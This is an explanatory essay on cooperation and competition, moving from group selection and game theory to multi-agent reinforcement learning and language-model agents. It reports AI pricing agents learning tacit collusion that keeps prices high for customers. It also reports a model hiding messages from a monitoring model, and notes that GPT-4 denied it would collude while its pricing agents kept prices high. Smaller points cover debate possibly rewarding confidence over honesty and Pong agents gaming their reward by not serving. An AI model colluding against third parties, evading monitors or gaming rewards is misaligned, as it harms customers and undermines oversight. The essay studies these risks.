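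Kerr and Godfrey-Smith deliberately leave aside whether one account gets the causes right. They describe Sober and Wilson as thinking that only the multi-level account shows what is really going on, although Sober and Wilson deny dismissing individual-level explanations altogether. The philosopher Samir Okasha, among others, holds that accounts can match mathematically and still differ in how well they represent causes.

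A small change to the example shows why this is plausible. Suppose one type of organism has 4 offspring and the other has 2, whoever their partners are. The three kinds of pair then produce 8, 6 and 4 offspring, just as they did in the giving game, but no organism does anything for another. Giving an organism a partner of the other type would distinguish the two cases, because it would change the organism's number of offspring in the giving game but not here. So there can be a fact about whether individuals help each other, even when we can't tell from the group totals.

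A group account is also not always available. Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* that altruism can evolve in populations where individuals interact only with their neighbours, but that such populations are not properly described in multi-level terms. If people stand in a ring and each helps the two people beside them, their neighbourhoods overlap, so no boundary separates one group from another.

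Even where groups are clear, competition among them doesn't necessarily produce the best overall outcome. *Evolutionary dynamics within and among competing groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2023) brings together models in which individuals compete inside groups while the groups compete with one another. When individuals can vary their behaviour continuously, selection among groups may lead to a compromise between individual and collective incentives that falls short of the social optimum. The population structures that most favour cooperation in a single group can also differ from those that favour it when groups compete.

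The game with tokens is less favourable still, because groups succeed by damaging other groups. A group whose members all give gets 3 each while its neighbours get −1, so selection among groups would reward giving while driving everyone's payoff towards 0. Wilson, though a leading defender of group selection, warns in *Managing multilevel cultural evolution in theory and practice* (2021) that unmanaged cultural evolution is far more likely to create problems than solutions.

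### Rivalry among language-model agents

If conflict with outsiders makes people cooperate, it might do the same for AI agents. In 2024, Charles Efferson and colleagues proposed that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups together reliably sustain human cooperation, even between people who have just met, though neither does so alone. They called this super-additive cooperation.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested the idea on three small open models. Six copies of a model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with the moves neutrally labelled "action a" and "action b". In one condition, there were no teams and every agent played every other. In another, agents were split into two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the combined condition, they played both their teammates and the other team. The table shows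 how often they cooperated.

| | No teams | Rival team only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi-4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito was the exception, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Rivalry alone did not make Qwen3 more cooperative, and it made Phi-4 less cooperative.

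The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the agents' instructions also changed. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest personal score when there were no teams, and the highest personal and group score in the combined condition. When two teammates play, mutual cooperation earns the team 6 points, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2. An agent seeking a high group score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if there is no rival group. To find out what rivalry adds, researchers would need a condition with a group score but no opposing group.

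The agents also cooperated more often on their first move, when they didn't know whom they were playing. Qwen3's rate rose from 27 percent without teams to 39 percent in the combined condition, and Phi-4's rose from 29 to 43 percent. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent with a group score had some reason to open with cooperation, and the increase doesn't necessarily show goodwill towards strangers.

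Pressure to survive has had different effects on cooperation in different experiments. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which this pressure made debating agents overly competitive and worse at their task. Winning the debate and doing the task well were separate goals, so agents could pursue one at the expense of the other. The paper also describes a simulated society, built by Dai and colleagues, in which similar pressures led to more cooperative social structures.

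A common goal doesn't guarantee cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) gave agents tasks that required information held by others. There was no rival group or conflict of interest, and agents lost nothing by sending information. Some of the eight models tested still withheld it, even though they were instructed to maximise the group's success and gained nothing by withholding.

Three small models are weak evidence for a general rule. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A team structure that works with one model may therefore have no effect on its successor.

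Even where rivalry does make agents better at working with teammates, they can use that skill for other purposes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that learning these skills can be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete. Phi-4's agents, for instance, learned nothing from the tournament that would make them cooperate more with the other team. They cooperated far more with teammates than with opponents, which is a sensible way to pursue a high group score.

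### The argument from levels

The token, the worms and the rival teams all invite the same conclusion, that cooperation is just competition seen from inside a group. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every act that helps some set of people harms some other set.
2. No set is privileged, in the sense that its gains and losses alone decide whether an act is cooperative.
3. An act that helps one set and harms another, when neither is privileged, is neither cooperative nor competitive in itself.
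4. So no act is cooperative or competitive in itself.

The token fits the first premise well. Six people can form 63 different sets of one or more. When one person gives up a token, the combined payoff rises for 7 of these sets, stays the same for 14 and falls for 42, so an observer can find a set to support almost any description of the gift.

But the premise isn't true of every act. The change in a set's total is the sum of the changes for its members, so no set loses exactly when no individual loses, as in any Pareto improvement. If all three members of a group put their tokens into the harmless pool, each gains 1 and the outsiders lose nothing, so none of the 63 sets is worse off. In the giving game, moving from mutual withholding to mutual giving likewise helps each player and both together.

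Manheim's *Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* gives examples from outside the laboratory. Small communities hold barn-raisings, larger ones collect dues for shared buildings, and countries tax their citizens to pay for schools and pensions. A barn-raising may not harm outsiders at all. A jealous neighbour would lose when the barn goes up, but that loss depends on the neighbour's preferences, so it needs evidence. Adding a fictitious loser, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, doesn't provide that evidence.

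A defender of the argument could say that outsiders always lose help they might have had, since the villagers could have spent the day on someone else's roof. Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, designed a game that separates withholding help from doing harm. They recruited football fans and supporters of political parties. In an older version of the game, people could help their own side with or without harming the other. In the new version, they could help their own side with or without helping the other. Helping only their own side in the new version leaves outsiders where they were, while choosing the harmful option in the older version makes outsiders poorer.

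Groups that don't harm each other can still lose a lot by not helping each other. Suppose six people, in two groups of three, each have one token. They can put it in their own group's harmless pool, which gives 1 to each of the three members, or in a global pool, which gives 0.8 to each of the six people. Someone who cares only about their own group will choose the harmless pool, because the group gets 3 from it and only 2.4 from the global pool. But if everyone does this, each person ends up with 3, when they could have had 4.8 by all choosing the global pool. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2026) study choices of this kind in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, and note that willingness to cooperate is not enough, because people must also work towards the same goal.

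Cooperation within groups can therefore crowd out something better while leaving no one worse off than if everybody had kept their tokens. It is harmful only if the baseline is the global pool. If every shortfall from the best possible outcome counted as harm, nearly every act would harm nearly everyone, including acts that no one would call competitive. The baseline has to be stated, and whether someone loses relative to it is then a question of fact.

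The second premise is more plausible, because different questions call for different levels. To predict whether a selfish person will give up a token, we should look at that person's payoff. To predict which of two groups will outgrow the other, we need the groups' totals. To judge whether the practice makes people better off overall, we need to count all six people. The widest level leaves nobody out, but it shouldn't decide what counts as cooperation. Bank robbers who carry out a careful plan together are plainly cooperating, which makes them dangerous, but they wouldn't count as cooperating if we judged by the total for everyone, including their victims.

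A group's interests can also conflict with those of its own members. Manheim observes that a stag hunt works with about a dozen people but becomes much riskier when it needs hundreds. If each person independently keeps a promise 99 percent of the time, twelve people will all keep theirs 89 percent of the time, but 300 people will do so only 5 percent of the time. Larger groups therefore depend more on formal rules and coercion, such as prison for people who don't pay their taxes. A tax may benefit the country while leaving a particular taxpayer worse off, even when no rival country is involved.

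The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. Whether an act is cooperative can be a matter of fact even if the act is cooperative only in relation to certain people. Similarly, Florence is north of Rome and south of Milan, whatever the traveller's attitude. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines its subject as helping individuals find ways to improve their joint welfare, and describes the problem as "relatively well defined" once someone has specified the situation and the agents involved.

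Manheim's definition of cooperation also specifies the parties and their options. Both sides must be able to benefit each other or defect, and they must actively decide to reciprocate. By this definition, gut bacteria don't cooperate with their host, because they can't decide anything. Children who tidy their room for a parent's reward don't cooperate either, because the parent isn't willing to defect and is really making a polite demand. Other writers use the word more loosely, but they can still apply their definitions to a particular case and decide whether it counts as cooperation.

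Giving the token is cooperative among the three members, if they can only keep it or give it, and harmful to the three outsiders. People inside and outside the group can both accept this description. The available options matter as well as the membership, because once there is also a harmless pool, a player can help the group just as much by putting the token there, without hurting anyone.

### Who counts

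People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about which parties should count, and the payoffs don't settle that question. In the game with tokens, a rule-maker who wants the highest total for Group A will encourage its members to give, while one who wants the highest total for all six players will forbid it. The second rule-maker also needs a way to compare one person's gains with another's, as the coco value did.

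The choice matters less when both sides can retaliate. If each group expects the other to do as it does, the options are 2 each for keeping and 0 each for giving. Both groups would sign a treaty to keep their tokens, even if their members cared only about their own side. They don't need to agree on whose welfare counts, because the treaty is better for each individual, each group and all six players together.

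Now suppose Group B has no tokens. If Group A's members all give, they get 3 each instead of 2, and Group B's members get −3 each instead of 0. Group A doesn't need a treaty, because Group B can't harm it. Group B could try to pay Group A's members not to give, since it would lose 9 in total and Group A would gain only 3. If Group B has nothing to offer, or no way to offer it, its losses will affect Group A's decision only if someone decides to count them. Customers are often in this position when sellers agree on a high price, whether the sellers are firms or AI agents acting for firms.

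## Cooperation and competition as choices in training AI agents

If Group A and Group B consist of AI agents, their developer can write Group B's losses into Group A's rewards before training starts. People would have to be persuaded, paid or compelled to take those losses into account. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together by trial and error, each from its own reward or from one that they share. The developer chooses these rewards, whereas an observer of people can only infer what they want and whose side they are on. The developer also decides how many agents there are and what each can see and remember.

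The rewards a developer sets determine which game the agents train on. A reward isn't quite the same as a payoff, though, because agents don't always learn to pursue what their developer rewards.

### Turning Pong into a cooperative game

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down the sides of the screen, and a player scores when the other misses the ball. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two agents to play it from the screen images alone. Each agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward each possible action will bring.

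The researchers fixed the penalty for missing the ball at −1 and changed only the reward for scoring. The game is zero-sum when scoring is worth 1, but when it is worth −1, both agents lose 1 whenever either misses, so they have a common interest. The table shows the shared and opposed parts of four versions of the game, using Kalai and Kalai's split, and how the agents played after training.

| Reward for scoring | Shared part, to each agent | Opposed part, to the scorer | What the agents did |
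|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | Hit angled shots off the walls and served quickly |
| **0** | −1/2 | 1/2 | Hit angled shots and avoided serving |
| **−0.75** | −7/8 | 1/8 | Kept long rallies going in some games but not others |
| **−1** | −1 | 0 | Kept long rallies going and avoided serving |

In the fully cooperative version, the agents often moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. They made a small share of their moves at random, and at the edge a random move could take them off course in only one direction.

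When the reward for scoring is between −1 and 0, both agents do best by keeping the ball in play forever, because both lose reward when the ball is lost. But if the reward is −0.75, for example, an agent that expects the rally to end soon has a reason to attack, because it would lose 0.75 by scoring and 1 by conceding. This may explain why the agents found the long rally less reliably at −0.75 than at −1.

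The cooperative agents also learned to avoid losing the ball by not serving it. Tampuu and colleagues wanted them to keep the ball in play, but penalized them only for losing it. The ball came back into play only when a random action launched it, which took about 400 time steps on average.

A developer can also make agents more cooperative by having each agent's reward include the other's, multiplied by a weight like w in the giving game. This would not have worked in ordinary Pong, because with a weight of 1, a point is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to both agents, so they have nothing to learn. The cooperative version needed a loss that both agents shared.

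Such weights are more useful in team games, where the agents can actually help one another. A developer can mix each agent's own reward with the team's average:

reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give a teammate 3. In a team of two, the gift raises the average reward by 1, so it raises the giver's mixed reward when τ, the weight on the team average, is above 1/2. In a team of five, the gift raises the average by only 2/5, so τ must be above 5/7. A weight that produces generous agents in a small team may therefore produce selfish ones in a larger team, even though the giver loses and the teammate gains the same amounts.

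### Contests that serve the developer

Developers often set agents against each other without caring which one wins. In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Tampuu and colleagues trained one agent this way in competitive Pong and another against the game's built-in opponent. When the two played each other, the self-play agent won by an average of 21 to 2. The other agent had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, which didn't help it against other players.

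Self-play can also teach skills that are useful outside the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, all zero-sum. This raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the score to only 39.7 percent. Training against fixed opponents failed because the models learned to exploit those opponents.

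When one model plays both sides of a game, its training has to correct for the advantage of each side. Suppose a win in tic-tac-toe earns 1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 80 percent of the time and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.6. Liu and colleagues subtract this average, so a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. The model then learns from doing better or worse than usual on that side, without getting credit for moving first. Without the correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

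These gains may partly reflect abilities the models already had. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) aims to improve models that already follow instructions well, and contrasts this with merely activating latent abilities in models that have only had basic training. In *SPIRAL*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained only 2 percentage points.

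More recently, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games. The model could invent rules but could not change the code that assigns rewards. A second model then built each game independently from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game in which the two versions produced different results. These checks matter because a mistake in the rules would change what agents learn from playing.

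Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing the games against itself. This raised the smaller model's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent, and self-play then raised it to 64.9 percent. When the smaller model instead imitated the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of training, it reached 60.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, and the games added a few points.

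Debate uses competition between models to help a judge evaluate answers that are hard to check directly. Two models argue for different answers, and the one that persuades the judge gets the reward. Developers hope that each model will expose the other's mistakes. If the judge sides with the truth with probability q, a debater wins with probability q by defending the true answer and 1 − q by defending a false one, so the contest rewards honesty only when q is above 1/2. If the judge tends to favour the more confident speaker, debate trains models to sound confident. The debaters' game is zero-sum in both cases, so we can't tell from its structure alone whether the judge benefits.

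The evidence on such contests is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues that used a game between a prover and a verifier to make models' answers easier to read. But Ma and colleagues' debating agents did worse at their task under pressure to survive. One possible remedy is to reward debaters for the quality of the whole debate, but this would also give them a common interest in pleasing the judge. If the judge likes a smooth discussion, both could gain by ignoring each other's weak arguments.

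Self-play doesn't make a game competitive if the players have something to gain from cooperating. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) proves that two copies of a simple learning program can learn to cooperate when they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, remembering only the previous round. The paper calls this collusion because the copies could be setting prices for rival sellers.

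### Why a shared reward is not enough

Giving all the agents the same reward removes any conflict of interest, but it makes it harder for each one to learn what it contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose each agent in a team either does something useful or does nothing, and every agent's reward is the total number of useful acts. At first, they all choose at random. A useful act adds 1 to the total, but the total also varies with what the other agents do. This variation is typically about 1 in either direction with 4 teammates, and about 5 with 100. An agent in the larger team therefore needs about 25 times as many rounds to detect its own effect as reliably.

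One solution is to subtract from each agent's reward what the team would have earned if that agent had done nothing. The agent then gets 1 for a useful act and 0 otherwise. The amount subtracted depends only on what the other agents do, so the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one, even though each agent now seems to be working for itself. The correction for seats in self-play works similarly. Li and colleagues explain that subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on an agent's own actions leaves the average training update unchanged and affects only how much the updates vary.

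It is often hard to work out what a team would have earned without one of its members. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of teams of language-model agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how errors such as an invented fact, a misdirected message or the misuse of a tool can spread from agent to agent until the original mistake is hard to find. They add that even when someone finds the cause, most such systems can't use the diagnosis to reorganise themselves.

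Agents that measure their own effect perfectly can still settle on a poor solution. Suppose two robots each receive 4 if both lift a heavy box, lose 3 if only one tries, and otherwise get 0. Each robot has five possible actions, one of which is lifting, and begins by choosing at random. A robot that lifts averages 1/5 × 4 − 4/5 × 3 = −1.6, while one that does something else averages −1/5 × 3 = −0.6. Both therefore learn to avoid lifting, and as each lifts less often, lifting becomes even worse for the other. They end up with 0 when each could have had 4, even though their rewards are always identical.

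Agents that cooperate successfully may do so only with the partners they trained with. In cooperative Pong, one pair of agents might learn to rally along the top edge of the screen and another pair along the bottom. Either pair could play for a long time, but if a developer put one agent from each pair together, they would wait at opposite edges and miss the ball. As in the game of naming the same number, the players need a shared convention, but here the convention is hidden inside a neural network. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has learned a minimax strategy keeps its guaranteed minimum expected payoff even against an unfamiliar opponent.

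### One agent or many

A single program that controlled both robots would not have the same problem. It could try lifting with both at once, receive a reward of 4, and learn to repeat the action. So instead of changing the reward, the developer can train one agent to control both robots.

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses self-driving cars of the same make that all receive the same software updates, based partly on data from one another. It is awkward to think of each of these cars as having its own AI, but owners may expect their cars to put the owners' safety first and keep their location private. One reason to meet these expectations is that people might otherwise refuse to buy the cars. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, selfish cars could save more lives than altruistic ones because more people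 would use them.

The boundary between agents can be different for what they know and what they want.

| | Cars share all their data | Cars keep their data separate |
|---|---|---|
| **All cars have one aim** | Effectively one agent with many bodies | A team whose members know different things |
| **Each car serves its owner** | Separate players with the same information | Separate players with private information |

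The boundary between agents can also be drawn in time. In the slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer considers two cars whose owners sell them. One erases its data but keeps the same aim, while the other keeps its data but starts to act for the new owner. Either could count as a new agent in one respect and the old agent in another.

The number of players can also differ from the number of neural networks. *SPIRAL* trains a single network to play as two opponents with opposite rewards. A team of copies can instead share a reward and act as one player.

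The boundary matters in practice when copies meet in a dilemma. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make passing each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can drive aggressively or defensively. If the payoffs are those of the giving game, with defensive driving as giving, two cars that decide separately will both drive aggressively. A developer who writes the software for both can choose only between making both drive defensively, which yields 2 each, and making both drive aggressively, which yields 0 each.

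Suppose the road also has cars from other developers, which always withhold. If a fraction f of the cars that ours meet run the same software, each of our cars loses 1 per meeting by always giving and gains 3f on average. A developer who cares only about its own cars should choose this policy when f is above 1/3. The same calculation applies to organisms that pair with their own type.

Conitzer points out that nearly any theory of rational choice would let the developer make this commitment. He is more doubtful about having the cars themselves reason as if each were choosing for both. Functional decision theory, under which agents reason roughly this way, can require an agent to carry out a disastrous threat even after the threat has failed.

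Developers who don't trust each other could let their agents read each other's code. Conitzer's slides describe a program, proposed by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, and neither developer gains by submitting a program that defects. But a trivial difference between the programs, such as an extra space, would make them defect.

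Caspar Oesterheld's 2018 version is less fragile. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate. Each level above then copies that decision, so both programs cooperate.

### Rewards that combine both

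Some training methods don't require the developer to choose between training agents as competitors and training them as teammates. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) adapts the coco value to games in which players move through a series of situations. Ordinary Q-learning estimates what an action is worth by adding its immediate reward to the value of the situation it leads to. Coco-Q sets the value of that next situation to what each player would get there under the coco value, including any payment between them.

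*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* gives a simple example. A tall player can reach 2 bananas alone, or all 4 by climbing on a short friend's shoulders. Without a payment, the friend gets nothing either way. The coco value gives 3 bananas to the tall player and 1 to the friend. If the players value a reward one step away at 90 percent of the same reward now, being one step from the tree is worth 2.7 bananas to the tall player and 0.9 to the friend, so the friend now has a reason to go to the tree.

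The split depends on who else is available. With a second short friend, the generalised value gives the tall player 10/3 bananas and each friend 1/3, because either friend can replace the other. Therefore, a developer who adds a spare helper to a system like this changes the bargaining even if the helper never does anything.

*Integrated cooperation and competition in multi-agent decision-making* (Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein, 2018) presents a method that first finds the best result the group can achieve. It then lets each agent pursue its own reward as long as the group's result doesn't fall below that best by more than a set amount, called the slack. The agents act as a team when the slack is zero and pursue only their own rewards when it is unlimited.

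The giving game shows how the slack works. Suppose the group's result is the total payoff, which is at most 4. Both players start by giving, then take turns changing their moves if the slack allows it.

| Slack | Result | Payoff to the first to choose | Payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less than 2** | Both give | 2 | 2 |
| **From 2 to less than 4** | Only the second player gives | 3 | −1 |
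| **4 or more** | Neither gives | 0 | 0 |

With a slack of 2, the first player can withhold, which reduces the total to 2. The second player would like to withhold too, but that would reduce the total to 0, so the rule forces them to keep giving. Wray and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. One agent could always exploit the other, and which one depended mainly on the order in which the algorithm updated them. They suggest dividing the slack fairly between agents as a topic for future work.

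Their experiments used two robots on a small grid, in simulation and in reality. The group's reward was higher when the robots were close together, and each robot could earn its own reward by pushing a box. In one version, pushing earned a higher reward when the robots were together, and more slack raised their individual rewards. In the other, pushing was the uncooperative move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and more slack lowered both the individual rewards and the group's. A developer who relaxes a team's common aim to help its members do better individually may therefore make them do worse.

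### What the kind of game still decides

A developer can choose the game, but the choice determines which training methods have guarantees. Methods based on Q-learning must estimate each future situation's value to each player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem gives a single value, and in a common-interest game the players can use the largest payoff in the table. But the game of the two diners has an equilibrium at each restaurant, with different payoffs, so assuming equilibrium play doesn't determine which values to use.

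| Kind of game | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-player zero-sum** | Minimax-Q | Learns an optimal strategy |
| **Two players who can make enforceable payments** | Coco-Q | Converges to the coco value |
| **General mixed-motive** | Nash-Q | Converges only under restrictive conditions |
| **Group aim with slack** | Wray and colleagues' method | Converges if the individual rewards form a finite potential game |

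The last guarantee applies to both of the robots' games, because the Prisoner's Dilemma and the diners' game are potential games. It ensures that the robots will stop changing their plans, but the plans they settle on may still be bad for them.

A learning method may still work without a guarantee that it will converge. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested their method on two grid games that violated the conditions of their proof, and it still converged consistently in the first. No one had proved that the networks in Tampuu and colleagues' experiment would converge either. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, studied games of pure common interest and pure conflict, where the theory is strongest, and said that convergence theorems do not indicate how well a method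 performs in practice.

Developers now often deploy general-purpose models in games that nobody trained them for. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten games to test fifteen models that can interpret images, and sorted the games by reward into the usual three classes. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a strong reference player. The table gives the average scores of three of the models for each class of game.

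| Class | Games | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Hanabi, Overcooked, Knights Archers Zombies | 33.6 | 19.5 | −0.9 |
| **Competitive** | Breakthrough, Kuhn Poker, Pong, Multi-agent Particle Environment | 43.2 | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| **Mixed-motive** | Coin Dilemma, Monster Hunt, Battle of the Colors | 13.4 | 15.2 | 23.9 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the models, 31.4, while 26 human players averaged 62.7. These models date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The class of a game was a poor guide to its difficulty. Among the competitive games, o3 scored 61.8 in Kuhn Poker but 8.6 in Pong, which the much simpler networks of 2017 had learned to play well by practising. Video games were hard in every class, perhaps because players must interpret the screen as well as choose a strategy.

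The mixed-motive scores are harder to interpret, because a low score can reflect a player's aims as well as its skill. In Coin Dilemma, o3 was better at collecting coins than the open model InternVL3-78B but less inclined to cooperate, and it scored −0.4 to InternVL3-78B's 5.0. When Xu and colleagues told o3 to be self-interested or cooperative, its behaviour and scores in these dilemmas changed significantly.

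## Judging cooperation among deployed AI agents

When o3 plays Coin Dilemma, nobody outside the game gains or loses, but an agent that sets prices for a shop affects the shop's owner, the owner of the shop next door and the customers of both, who want different things from it. Whether such agents should cooperate more depends on who would benefit and who would be harmed.

### Failing to cooperate and failing to compete

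*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete.

| Failure | What people want | Agents' goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | Cooperation | The same | Two cars block an ambulance |
| **Conflict** | Cooperation | Partly different | Fishing boats empty a lake |
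| **Collusion** | Competition | Usually partly different | Rival sellers keep prices high |

An experiment demonstrated miscoordination between two versions of GPT-3.5 trained on different traffic rules. One had learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian ones. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both had the same aim, but like Pong agents from different pairs, they had learned incompatible conventions.

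Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. By this definition, mutual withholding in the giving game is a conflict, although neither player does anything hostile. Suppose the players are two firms, and withholding means cutting prices. Customers want both firms to cut, and if the firms keep prices high, the failure is collusion. The firms' payoffs are the same in both descriptions. If customers also count as players, as in the version with an added player, low prices are no longer a conflict, because raising them would hurt the customers.

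People may therefore judge the same behaviour a success or a failure, depending on whether they want the agents to cooperate. A firm may be glad if its pricing agent cooperates with a rival's, while its customers are not. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a survey by Idowu and colleagues that lists this "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge in preventing collusion.

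Collusion can also occur outside markets. A developer who uses one AI system to watch another relies on the two not helping each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message for another in innocent-looking text, while an equally capable model looked for hidden messages. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 18 percent. A test of how well the sender and receiver worked together would have given GPT-4 the higher score.

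### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, with both programs' prices from the previous period as its only input. They could not send messages, and nobody told them to collude. In a single round of competition, each seller would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.9.

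Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the cartel based on the giving game, the competitive profit is 0 and the monopoly profit is 2, so firms that averaged a profit of 1.7 would have a profit gain of 85 percent. The programs' average gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

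High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore tried conditions in which collusion should be impossible or pointless. Programs without memory, which couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price, made only modest extra profits. When the researchers made the programs value the next period's profit at 35 percent of the current period's, down from 95 percent, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. In the main experiment, when one program cut its price, its rival responded by cutting too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs learned this strategy, a more forgiving version of grim trigger, by trial and error.

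In one typical setting, the pricing programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, although their prices began to rise much earlier. For two shops that changed their prices every minute, 850,000 periods would last about 19 months.

Real markets also provide evidence. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and according to Hammond and colleagues, this raised margins by 28 percent in places with two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins rose after both firms in a local market had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. The difference suggests that the programs were responding to each other, though the stations that adopted them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

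### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or suggesting that it punish a rival.

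The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that profit was the goal, while the second pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the second version hadn't told agents anything new.

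To find out why the agents kept their prices up, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Notes about price wars therefore affected prices, but probably explain only part of how high they were. Fish and colleagues also obtained high prices with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. GPT-4 answered no when they asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, so a merchant can't rule out the problem by asking.

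Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and the highest price allowed is 0.36. They compared two ways of deploying language models as sellers, always pairing two agents of the same kind.

| | Frequent pricing | Periodic pricing |
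|---|---|---|
| **What the agent sees** | A full history, including its rival's prices | A summary of its own results |
| **What it decides** | One price in every period | A probability for each of 21 prices, every 25 periods |
| **Buyers' share of the gains from trade** | 15% | 95% |

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market like the one used by Fish and colleagues. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, removed about half of the increase over the competitive level. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

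Hiding sellers' prices from each other does not necessarily protect buyers. When Bichler and colleagues paired a frequent-pricing agent with one that gave probabilities in every period, the average price near the end was 0.356 when both could see each other's prices. It was still 0.26 when the second agent could not see the first's prices, because it could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second followed with a lower price and took 71 percent of the profit. Each of these results came from a single run, as did those with more sellers. Three frequent-pricing agents ended with an average price of 0.26, while four settled at the maximum of 0.36, although economists generally expect collusion to be harder with more firms.

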